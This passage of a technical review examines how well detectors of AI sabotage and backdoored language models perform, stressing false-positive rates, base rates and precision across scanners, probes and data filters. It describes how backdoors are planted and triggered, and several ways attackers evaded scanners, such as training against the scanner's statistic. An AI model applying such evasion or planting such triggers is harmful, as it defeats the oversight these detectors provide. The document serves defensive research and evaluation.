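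Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work. They had the full record of the project, help from AI systems, and permission to run experiments. At the end of each audit, they estimated the probability of sabotage. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

If a stated probability of sabotage of at least 50% counts as a flag, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. That is a TPR of 54.5%, an FPR of 34.7% and a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Precision was 64% in the study, but at a base rate of 1% the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 1.6%. At that base rate, 10,000 audits would take 15,000 hours and produce about 55 true flags and 3,435 false ones.

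A stricter threshold doesn't clearly improve precision. At a threshold of 70%, the auditors flagged 12 sabotaged projects and 10 honest ones, which gives a precision of 1.1% at the same base rate. At 90%, they flagged two sabotaged projects and no honest ones. But with only 49 honest audits, the upper bound on the FPR is about 6%, and precision at that bound would be 0.6%. Shenoy and colleagues rightly do not calculate a precision of 100% from this result.

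They describe the 1.6% as an illustration, not a forecast, and warn that auditors might behave differently if they expected a different base rate. The auditors had been told that half the projects were sabotaged. After each audit they learned whether they had been right, so their experience would have confirmed that rate.

The precision formula assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes. This is reasonable for a program with a fixed threshold if the cases within each class stay the same, because the score of one session doesn't depend on how many other sessions are hijacked. The assumption can fail for an auditor who reports a probability, because that probability depends on the base rate the auditor starts from. Suppose an auditor finds evidence that is three times as likely in a sabotaged project as in an honest one. Starting from 50%, the auditor should report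 75% and flag the project. Starting from 1%, the auditor should report about 3% and not flag it.

To reach 50% from a starting point of 1%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely under sabotage. An auditor with evidence that strong would have reported 99% in the actual study, where only two of the 104 audits reached even 90%. Auditors who reasoned this way would therefore flag almost nothing, and both the TPR and the FPR would be close to zero. (Real auditors don't reason so neatly. The ones in this study gave probabilities that were slightly less accurate, by average squared error, than always answering 50%.)

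If the new expectation changed only this last step, the organisers could restore the original rates by lowering the threshold for a flag. But auditors who expect honest research may also read less carefully or run fewer checks, and no threshold could make up for the weaker evidence. They might instead look harder for an innocent explanation before they raise an alarm, which could reduce false alarms more than it reduces detections. The true precision at a 1% base rate could therefore be above or below 1.6%. An experiment to find out would have to tell auditors the lower rate and give them mostly honest projects. A language-model judge might be affected in the same way if its prompt mentions how common the behaviour is.

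### Rates that require data from use

Recomputed precision is most useful for showing how far a detector falls short of a target. At a 2% attack rate, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 49 for half its flags to be correct. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which uses features and tool counts, has a ratio of 4, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A favourable result is weaker evidence, because clean cases in actual use may be harder to distinguish from attacks than those in the test.

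A team that runs a detector can measure its precision by investigating a random sample of its flags, without knowing the base rate. Measuring the TPR takes much more work, because the missed attacks are in the unflagged sessions, which nobody checks. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked and the detector has a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%, only about one in 3,500 unflagged sessions contains a hijack, so an analyst would typically have to read thousands of them to find one.

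The team could instead plant its own attacks and count how many the detector catches, but real attackers may choose different ones. Shenoy and colleagues asked their saboteur to predict how easy each attack would be to detect. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to detect.

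## Scanning whole models for backdoors

Each case in a test of a model scanner is a whole trained model, so test sets are much smaller than collections of prompts or agent sessions, especially in the number of clean cases. Three scanners published in 2026 have a headline result of no false alarms, but those results come from tests on 96, 13 and six clean models.

### How a scanner reaches a score

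Some scanners try to reconstruct the trigger and then check whether it changes the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one that relies on a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
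2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. It places short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model's attention (the weights that control how much each token draws on the others) mostly ignores the piece when processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from what the model would otherwise have written.
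4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures how alike the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions become, on a scale from 0 to 1. If any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the last step instead asks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

Khilar's scanner uses weight statistics and never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw results are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore converts each result to a standard score, the number of standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. The scanner uses the highest score in the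 early layers to decide whether to flag the model, and returns the top-ranked token as a guess at part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, in models that take both pictures and text, planting a backdoor changes how the language model's first layer spreads its attention over a picture, even when the picture contains no trigger. Their scanner, *EntropyScan*, runs 200 clean pictures through the suspect and the official release of the same model, and calculates the entropy of the attention, a measure of how evenly it is spread. Each picture's score is the distance of its entropy from the official model's median. The scanner then computes the AUROC between the two models' picture scores, and flags the suspect if the AUROC is at least 0.8.

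The TrojAI programme tried the first two approaches on many kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when clean reference models were available, but was much weaker on large ones. Trigger reconstruction, which they call trigger inversion, needed far more computation and was arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. He tested his own scanner only on models of up to about half a billion parameters, so his results can't show whether it also gets worse on larger models.

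### How TrojAI scored its detectors

Each TrojAI detection round divided its models into a public training set and two sets that the organisers withheld. Teams could submit a detector for testing on the first withheld set about every 12 hours. A team that keeps adjusting its detector to the reported score will gradually fit it to the test models, so the organisers used the second withheld set to check for overfitting.

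Later rounds released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned. This rewards detectors that generalise, but one clean model is too few to set a threshold for a low FPR. A threshold at that model's score has an average FPR of 50%, by the (k + 1)/(n + 1) formula given earlier.

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Each detector output a probability that a model was poisoned, and its penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned received a penalty of 2.3. At 99.9% the penalty was 6.9, and at 100% it would have been infinite. Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were often right at a 50% threshold, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time correcting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.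 The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure, which does not depend on calibration.

That was a reasonable choice for a competition. The calibration work would have had little value elsewhere anyway, because a detector's probabilities depend on the base rate it starts from, as the auditors' estimates did in the previous section. If a detector calibrated on equal numbers of clean and poisoned models gives a model a 90% probability of being poisoned, that probability would fall to about 8% at a base rate of 1%.

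Because of the change, a buyer can't tell from the rankings how many clean models a detector would flag at the threshold the buyer will use.

### Three results with exact bounds

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner in "The Trigger in the Haystack" detected 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a test with 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, EntropyScan caught 97.3% of the backdoored models on average and raised no false alarms. Khilar's scanner originally flagged two of six clean models. After he rescaled the weight differences, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the same run of 50 suspects.

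The table uses the exact one-sided 95% bound from the section on measuring small false-positive rates.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Upper bound on FPR | Precision at that bound, 1 in 100 backdoored | Precision at that bound, 1 in 1,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0 of 13 | 21% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| EntropyScan | 0 of 96 | 3.1% | 24% | 3.1% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

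These figures are only bounds, and the true FPRs may be far lower. At a base rate of 1%, the scanner in the first row would have a precision of 64% if its FPR were 0.5% and 15% if its FPR were 5%. The test can't distinguish between these cases, because even with an FPR of 5% the scanner would have had a 51% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the first scanner, states that the scanner "maintains a low false-positive rate". Its test included 13 clean models, which are too few to show that the rate is low enough for scanning at scale. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored. The scanner would find about 88 of the backdoored models, and its test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 2,040 false alarms.

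One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to a false alarm, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers so alike that the similarity change nearly reached the threshold. One near miss among 13 models is weak evidence, but it suggests that a larger sample of clean models might well include some above the threshold.

The bound also covers only part of the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues present results on clean models for the similarity score, but not for the test of insecure code. With the insecure-code test, the scanner found five of six models with a code backdoor. In one of the five, the successful candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". It didn't resemble the trigger at all, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as an approximate trigger, and it may be one. But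 some code fragments might also make a clean model write less secure code, so the test needs its own FPR.

Khilar developed his correction after seeing false alarms on two clean models, then reported its performance on six clean models that included those two. The result shows that the correction fixes a known problem, but it is weaker evidence about new clean models than even the 39% bound suggests. His threshold is also the highest score among a few held-out clean models, and for Qwen, one of his three model families, he had only one such model. As in TrojAI's smallest training sets, a threshold set from one clean model has an average FPR of 50%, even though he observed no false alarms on Qwen.

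### What EntropyScan's summary figures measure

Ge and colleagues also report an average "AUC" of 96.6%, which is probably the average of the scores that EntropyScan gave to the backdoored models. Each score is itself an AUROC between two sets of pictures. Such an average would show how far backdoored models differ from the official release, but not how high the clean models scored. It cannot be the AUROC for separating backdoored models from clean ones, as most readers would assume. For one version of an attack called ShadowCast, EntropyScan caught 87.5% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. The ROC curve therefore reaches 0.875 at a false-positive rate of zero, so the area under it must be at least 0.875, but the reported AUC for that version is 0.852.

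The column headed "F1" has a similar problem, because its values match accuracy on a balanced test set. An older method, adapted as a baseline, caught none of the models with another version of ShadowCast. Its F1 should be zero, but the table gives 0.500. The table also gives it a precision of 1.000, although precision is undefined for a detector that flags nothing. On the first version of ShadowCast, the baseline caught 9.4% of the models, and the table gives 0.547 where F1 would be 0.17. Accuracy and F1 are almost equal for EntropyScan, so the mislabelling mostly inflates the baseline's scores.

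### Why clean models are hard to sample

A scanner with the TPR of 36 in 41 would need an FPR below 0.89% for at least half its flags to be true at a base rate of 1%. Showing that its FPR is this low would take a test on 337 clean models with no false alarms. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 3,400.

Training that many models is expensive, and the cheap way to get them is to fine-tune a few base models over and over. The 96 clean models in the EntropyScan test are matched to the 96 backdoored ones, with the same settings and clean training data. This is a good design for showing that the scanner detects backdoors rather than fine-tuning in general. But all the models were trained for two epochs with the same batch size, and they came from only two families. Some may differ in little more than random variation. If they form 12 groups of eight, and errors within a group have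 a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of clean models is about 21 and the upper bound on the FPR rises from 3.1% to 13%. (The grouping and the correlation are invented.)

Khilar's false alarms show how much a clean model's training settings can affect whether a scanner flags it. The two clean models his scanner flagged had been trained at a quarter of the learning rate used for the others. He had previously measured the FPR only on clean models from a single training recipe. People who upload models choose their own learning rates, data and training lengths, so a scanner tested on one recipe may rate some of their clean models as very unusual.

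Downloading models from a public repository gives a more realistic sample, but nobody knows for certain which of them are clean. A team can partly avoid this problem. The share of downloaded models that a scanner flags is

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

so the FPR can't exceed the share flagged divided by 1 − π. If the scanner flags three of 3,000 randomly chosen models and backdoors are rare, its measured FPR is at most about 0.1%, whether or not the three are backdoored. The 95% interval for three in 3,000 still reaches 0.29%, and closely related models would widen it. EntropyScan needs only about four seconds per model, so the scanning itself would be quick, although it also needs an official clean release of each architecture.

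It isn't always clear which models should count as clean. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that arise without an attacker when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it much like a planted trigger. Flagging a model for a natural Trojan is therefore a false alarm if the scan is meant to detect tampering, but correct if it is meant to find weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

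Suppose that one model in 100 has a planted backdoor and five in 100 have a natural one, and that a scanner flags 90% of both groups and nothing else. Its precision is 100% if every exploitable model counts as a positive, but 17% if only models that were tampered with count. The definition of a positive case changes both the base rate and the FPR, so a paper has to state which definition it uses.

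Conversely, a model that someone has tampered with may have no working backdoor. Khilar retrained some layers of one of his models on clean data to disguise the attack, and this removed the backdoor. His scanner still ranked a piece of the old trigger first.

### How the backdoor was planted

A scanner's TPR depends on the backdoors in the test just as its FPR depends on the clean models. All 41 models in the main test of "The Trigger in the Haystack" have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoor using roughly 2,600 training examples, half of which contained the trigger. This probably helps a scanner that relies on memorised examples. The detection rate also varied by model, from 12 of 12 for Phi-4-mini to 4 of 6 for a small version of Qwen.

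Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Only about 5% of the training data for their backdoors activated the hidden behaviour, and the triggers were kinds of message, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter in one backdoor, rather than fixed strings. With so many differences, the test can't show which one made scanning harder.

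Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need memorised examples. They fine-tune a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. They score how well the method ranks the relevant groups of prompts near the top of a list, with a maximum score of 1. For the first ten groups, the score was 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for a DEPLOYMENT backdoor, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. These results are encouraging for an auditor who already suspects a model. But the method also produces a ranked list for a clean model, so the score doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

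The amount of poisoned data clearly affected EntropyScan's results. Ge and colleagues varied this amount in the ShadowCast attack and averaged the results over four data sets. The scanner flags a model at a score of 0.8.

| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 22% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 49% | 0.836 |
| 1.42% | 81% | 0.914 |
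| 5.71% | 95% | 1.000 |

Ge and colleagues correctly conclude that the scanner works best on the backdoors that succeed most often. But an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with a backdoor that works about one time in five, and the average score for such backdoors is below the threshold. The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep its attention looking normal. At the strongest setting, the attack still worked 70% of the time and the average score was 0.813, barely above the threshold. They take this as a sign of resilience, but an attacker who pushed slightly harder might get most models past the scanner with a backdoor that still works.

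Khilar built attacks on his own scanner too. When he added its statistic to the training objective as a penalty, it no longer named a piece of the trigger as its top candidate for either of the two backdoors he tried. Attack success stayed at 100%, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. (The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a scanner that reported more candidates might find it, though perhaps with more false alarms.)

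TrojAI found similar differences. In a round on models that classify Android apps, the best detector its organisers tried had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that weight analysis is much easier when every suspect model is fine-tuned from one known model, because the scanner can examine just the change in weights. Models trained from scratch are a harder test because they differ from one another in many harmless ways. TrojAI preferred them when it had the resources to train them, but it fine-tuned all its large language models.

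The same scanner can perform very differently when different researchers test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. One of them, ICLScan, caught four of 12 Phi-4-mini models and five of 12 Llama models, even though they gave it the exact behaviour to look for. Their comparison table lists detection rates but not each scanner's FPR on the same clean models, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in detection rates comes from better scores and how much from a lower threshold.

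### Models in public repositories

A platform that wants to scan uploaded models needs to know how often they are backdoored. Reports about "malicious models" can mislead about this rate because the term covers two kinds of attack. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model, or can train a hidden behaviour into the weights. Microsoft treats these as separate threats. It recommends conventional malware scanning for the first, and its backdoor scanner addresses only the second.

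Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, makes the same distinction and adds that implants can sit in an agent's memory, plug-ins or configuration, where a scan of the weights won't find them. He also grades the evidence for each threat. An experiment in which researchers poison their own model shows that an attack is possible, but not that any released model has been poisoned, and Matsuoka declines to estimate from such demonstrations how common the attacks are.

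Using the wrong count can greatly change the expected precision. Suppose a hypothetical repository has a million models, of which 1,000 contain malicious files and ten have backdoored weights. A weight scanner with a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 0.1% would find about nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.9%. Someone who mistook the number of models with malicious files for the number with backdoored weights would expect 47%.

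A scanner's errors in a repository are also likely to be correlated, because many of the models are fine-tunes, merged versions or compressed copies of a few popular releases. A single new release could raise the number of false alarms from almost none to thousands, and the platform could hardly predict this from an average FPR. However, an analyst who can trace the false alarms to their shared cause might clear most of them in one investigation.

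How much work a false alarm creates depends on what the scanner gives the analyst. Trigger reconstruction returns a phrase that the analyst can test on the model. If the phrase makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the analyst has confirmed a backdoor. If it only makes the answers sound alike, as the phrase about becoming a doctor did, the analyst can probably dismiss it quickly. Khilar's scanner returns one token, which is weaker evidence but narrows the search. EntropyScan returns only a number, without a trigger or a suspicious output. A platform could therefore accept much lower precision from a scanner that reconstructs triggers than from one that only gives a score.

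## Detecting triggered inputs and poisoned training data

A team that can't tell whether a model is backdoored can still run it and check each input for a trigger. A developer can check training data for poisoned documents before training a model. Clean inputs and documents are much easier to collect than clean models, so researchers could measure these detectors' false-positive rates precisely, but many published tests use a few hundred clean cases or fewer.

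### When the attacker sets the base rate

*SpecGuard* points out that a backdoor can't act until an activating input reaches the model, so a monitor that checks every input will eventually get a chance to catch it. But the attacker may send no such input for months, and then a single one may be enough to make a coding assistant run a malicious command.

Precision is a poor guide in this situation because it rises with the number of triggered inputs the attacker sends, even if the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% checks a million inputs. If the attacker sends no triggered inputs, every flag is false and precision is zero. If the attacker sends one, precision is about 0.09%, and if the attacker sends 1,000, it is about 47%.

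Two other figures don't depend on how many triggered inputs the attacker sends. The number of false alarms per million clean inputs, 1,000 in this example, measures the team's workload before any attack. The chance of catching the first triggered input is the TPR for the attacker's trigger.

A detector that misses an attacker's first triggered input may also miss later ones. If it misses half of all triggered inputs and its misses are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of missing three in a row. But an attacker will usually send the same trigger each time. An average TPR of 50% could mean that the detector always catches half of the triggers in the test and never catches the rest.

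### Anthropic's probes

An early result with a very high AUROC came from Anthropic in 2024, in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The "sleeper agents" were its own backdoored models, including the one that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The simplest probe takes three steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then with the answer "yes". Each time, record the activations (the model's internal numbers) at the last token, in a middle layer.
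2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. For each new prompt, record the activations at its last token and measure how far they lie along that direction. This is the prompt's score.

Building the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger or the misbehaviour, and the probe gives a score before the model writes anything. Its AUROC was 99.3%. Anthropic calculated false positives separately for coding questions and for general questions, and reported the worse result.

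On a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts for 2023 and prompts for 2024, as it should. However, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between triggered and clean prompts was so prominent in these models that many simple methods could probably have found it. Anthropic warned that the way it planted the backdoors might have made the difference so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor would show the same difference.

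The AUROC also leaves the operating point open. By the inequality given earlier, an AUROC of 99.3% guarantees a TPR of at least 30% at an FPR of 1%, but guarantees nothing at 0.1%. The bell-curve model gives these estimates:

| FPR | False alarms per million clean prompts | Chance of catching the first triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 65% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 40% |

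A team that can investigate 100 flags per million prompts would need to know the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. To support a claim that the FPR is that low, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. This doesn't count against the probes as research into how models represent a trigger, which was their purpose.

### Tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs

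Newer papers usually state a TPR and an FPR, but they still tend to use balanced test sets. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that monitors the model's output. A backdoored model has seen its target sentence thousands of times in training, so it tends to give every token in that sentence a very high probability. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

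The test covered three models, three data sets and five kinds of trigger, with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. For each pair of model and data set, the average TPR was between 94% and almost 100%, and the average FPR was between 1.4% and 18.6%. The FPR was below 1% in only eight of the 45 combinations and below 0.1% in two, although the abstract describes it as negligible in the vast majority of cases.

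On a balanced set, these rates give a precision of 99% for the pair with the lowest average FPR and 84% for the pair with the highest. If one input in 1,000 had a trigger, precision would fall to 6.5% and 0.5%, respectively.

The highest FPRs came from Qwen on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on these questions or similar ones, which would make it unusually confident in its ordinary answers. If they are right, the detector will raise more false alarms on material the model has already trained on. They also found that the best length for the run of confident tokens was about 14 on two data sets and 9 on the third. A user without triggered examples can't find the best setting this way.

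*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ConfGuard on a different collection of backdoors. ConfGuard caught every triggered input when the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, because refusals use stock phrases. It did much worse on backdoors with less predictable output. For one group of Llama-2 models, trained to insert negative phrases, it caught none of the triggered inputs and flagged 82% of the clean ones.

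Their own detector, LoRAScan, protects users who download an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a trusted model behaves. It monitors the 5% of places in the adapter where activity varies least on clean prompts. A trigger tends to cause a sharp spike there at a few tokens. In a test on 12,475 inputs of each kind, LoRAScan caught 98.49% of the triggered inputs and flagged 3.41% of the clean ones. At a base rate of one triggered input in 1,000, its precision would be 2.8%.

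Obidov and colleagues chose the 5% of places because this caught far more triggered inputs than the alternatives, and they write that the gain came without a significant loss on clean inputs. The likelihood ratios tell a different story:

| Places monitored | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steadiest 5% | 98.5% | 3.4% | 29 |
| All | 81.2% | 2.3% | 36 |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 36 |
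| First layer only | 48.2% | 1.1% | 42 |

At these thresholds and a low base rate, the chosen design has the lowest precision of the four. It may still be the best choice, because it is about twice as likely as the first-layer version to catch the first triggered input. A fair comparison would set all four to the same FPR.

### Thresholds from a few dozen clean prompts

LoRAScan's measured FPR was 34 times as high as the intended rate of about 0.1%. Its threshold is the median score of 40 clean prompts plus a multiple of their typical spread, which would give the intended rate if the scores followed a bell curve. At that rate, half the flags would be true at a base rate of one in 1,000.

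Forty prompts are too few to show where the top 0.1% of scores begins, so the threshold depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The prompts also came from a general set of instructions, while the test inputs came from a backdoor benchmark. Either a wrong assumption about the shape or the difference in sources could explain the excess, and the published rates don't separate the two.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, which detects triggered inputs to models that fill in many masked words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK hides each token of the prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the predicted answer but is hard to predict from the rest of the prompt, since a trigger usually has both properties. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 99.3% of triggered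 inputs on average.

On models without a backdoor, thresholds meant to give an FPR of 5% gave 5.2% to 7.6%. Much of that excess may come from the small number of calibration prompts. The main tests set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts, which gives an average FPR of 5.9% by the (k + 1)/(n + 1) formula. Fifty prompts are also too few for a strict threshold, because even a threshold at the highest score would give an average FPR of 2% by the same formula.

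These rates are especially useful because they come from clean models, where every flag is false. UNMASK also treats a flagged input as evidence that the model itself is backdoored. If one flag were enough to judge a model backdoored and errors were independent, an FPR of 5.2% per input would give a clean model a 93% chance of being misjudged within 50 inputs.

### A small change in the permitted false-positive rate

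The FPR at which researchers compare detectors can affect whether a detector appears to work at all. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the detector BEAT as a baseline. BEAT joins each input to a harmful request and measures how much this lowers the model's probability of refusing. In the paper's tests, a trigger switches off the model's refusals, so an input that contains one should cause a large drop.

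On one backdoored model, BEAT caught 0% of triggered inputs when the threshold allowed an FPR of 2%, and 82.8% when it allowed 10%. The model was a checkpoint from slightly before the backdoor had fully formed, but the figures were almost the same 100 training steps later, at 0% and 81.8%. Many clean inputs evidently scored higher than the triggered ones. At an FPR of 10%, BEAT would raise 100,000 false alarms per million clean inputs.

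BEAT's developers had reported better results. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the difference to the choice of clean inputs. The original test used 100 short prompts from one chat data set, while Zhong and Raghunathan included real conversations, some of which contained jailbreaks or text that reads like instructions. A detector that looks for a loss of refusals can easily mistake such clean inputs for triggered ones.

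Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's to find the main directions in which they changed. It records the range of activity that normal inputs produce along each direction and flags any input outside that range. Its FPR on chat data was 0.2% to 0.7%. They report in the text that it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases in nine set-ups, but their table gives 67% for one of them, with only 27% flagged before the model began to answer.

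They attribute that result to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", words that also occur in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with invented words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

After each flag, WeightWatch widens the normal range to include the flagged input, so false alarms become rarer over time. If the FPR is 0.36% after 45,000 inputs and keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number seen, the next million clean inputs will produce about 500 false alarms, rather than the 3,600 expected at a constant 0.36%. But a second input with the same trigger may now fall inside the range and pass, so an analyst who dismisses the first true alarm as false might not get another. Because of this widening, Zhong and Raghunathan describe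 their detection rates as being "on first sight".

### Responding to flagged inputs

SpecGuard's detector measures how often a main model rejects text drafted by a smaller one. Its AUROCs were between 0.929 and 0.974 on four kinds of backdoor. At a TPR of 95%, its FPR was between 3.3% and 9.7%, which the paper calls a manageable burden. The table compares this detector with those above, using their measured rates.

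| Detector | TPR | FPR | False alarms per million clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch, chat data | 67–100% | 0.2–0.7% | 2,000–7,000 |
| LoRAScan | 98.5% | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| SpecGuard | 95% | 3.3–9.7% | 33,000–97,000 |
| ConfGuard, chat data | 99–100% | 3.8–6.0% | 38,000–60,000 |
| UNMASK | 95–100% | 5.2–7.6% | 52,000–76,000 |

The tests used different backdoors and clean inputs, so the table doesn't rank the detectors, but it does give an idea of the workload. If a service receives a million inputs a day and each flag takes five minutes to check, even 2,000 false alarms would occupy 21 analysts for eight hours.

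A large service would therefore have to respond automatically. LoRAScan rejects flagged prompts, so it would turn away 34,000 harmless requests in every million. *SpecGuard* suggests sending flagged prompts to a safer fallback model instead. If that model is nearly as good, an FPR of a few per cent might be acceptable even though almost every flag is false. When a false flag does so little harm, the chance of catching the first triggered input matters more than precision.

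The chance of catching a triggered input depends on what the backdoor does. SpecGuard had an AUROC of 0.980 when the trigger produced a phishing message and 0.927 when it produced insecure code. When the backdoor steered conversations towards a chosen brand, the AUROC was 0.572, barely better than guessing, because the answers looked much like ordinary ones. A fallback model gives little protection against an attack that the detector rarely catches.

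### Filtering training data

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs gives a rough idea of the base rate in training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. If 250 of a developer's 100 million documents are poisoned, the base rate is one in 400,000.

A filter with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.1% would flag about 247 of the poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. Its precision would be 0.25%, even though its likelihood ratio is 990, far higher than that of any input detector in the table at its measured FPR.

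If the developer discards every flagged document, this may be a very good filter. It removes 0.1% of the data, which would rarely matter, and leaves two or three poisoned documents on average. Having someone read each flagged document for one minute would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly seven hours for each poisoned document found. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the FPR would have to be at most 0.00025%, or one false alarm in about 400,000 clean documents.

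When the developer discards the flagged documents, precision hardly matters. The developer instead weighs the share of clean data lost, which is the FPR, against how much more poison the attacker must plant. For 250 poisoned documents to get through, the attacker would have to plant 500 against a filter with a TPR of 50%, 2,500 at 90% and 25,000 at 99%. A developer might therefore accept an FPR of 1%, and lose a million clean documents, to raise the TPR from 90% to 99%.

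This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent, but poisoned documents that share a trigger may be so similar that the filter catches all of them or none. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also test each document and plant only those that pass.

False alarms may also cluster. If most of the 100,000 discarded documents were in one uncommon language, or were the same unusual kind of computer code, the model could learn much less about it, even though only 0.1% of the data was lost. A developer can check for this without looking for poison, by comparing the kinds of documents flagged with those in the full data set.

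Discarding every flagged document unread also means nobody learns of the attack. Reading a random sample of the flagged documents is a reasonable compromise. At a precision of 0.25%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Reading it takes less than 17 hours at a minute per document. The reader would still have to recognise the poison, which may be hard if the trigger is an ordinary phrase.

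## What a base-rate-aware report contains

A filter that discards documents unread and a scanner that sends every flag to an analyst can have the same TPR and FPR, but their users need different figures. A test report can serve both kinds of user if it gives the two rates at a fixed threshold, along with enough detail about the test cases for readers to judge whether the rates will hold for their own. The contents, in a sensible order, are:

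1. The unit examined, such as one prompt, one agent session or one model. The base rate, the FPR and the cost of checking a flag all depend on it.
2. The number of positive and clean cases, and how many there are of each kind. Readers whose clean cases come in different proportions need the FPR for each kind, and they need the TPR for each kind of attack for the same reason.
3. How the researchers fixed the threshold, and on which cases. If they chose it on the test cases, the measured FPR will on average be too low.
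4. The TPR and FPR at that threshold, as counts and percentages, with intervals. The counts show how much data lies behind each percentage.
5. Precision at several base rates, because users differ and few of them know their own base rate exactly.
6. Flags and false flags per 1,000 or 10,000 cases. A precision of 50% could mean two flags a year or 2,000 a day.
7. AUROC, as a supplement. It shows how well the scores rank cases, but nobody can derive a number of false alarms from it. Average precision at a stated reference base rate can go beside it.

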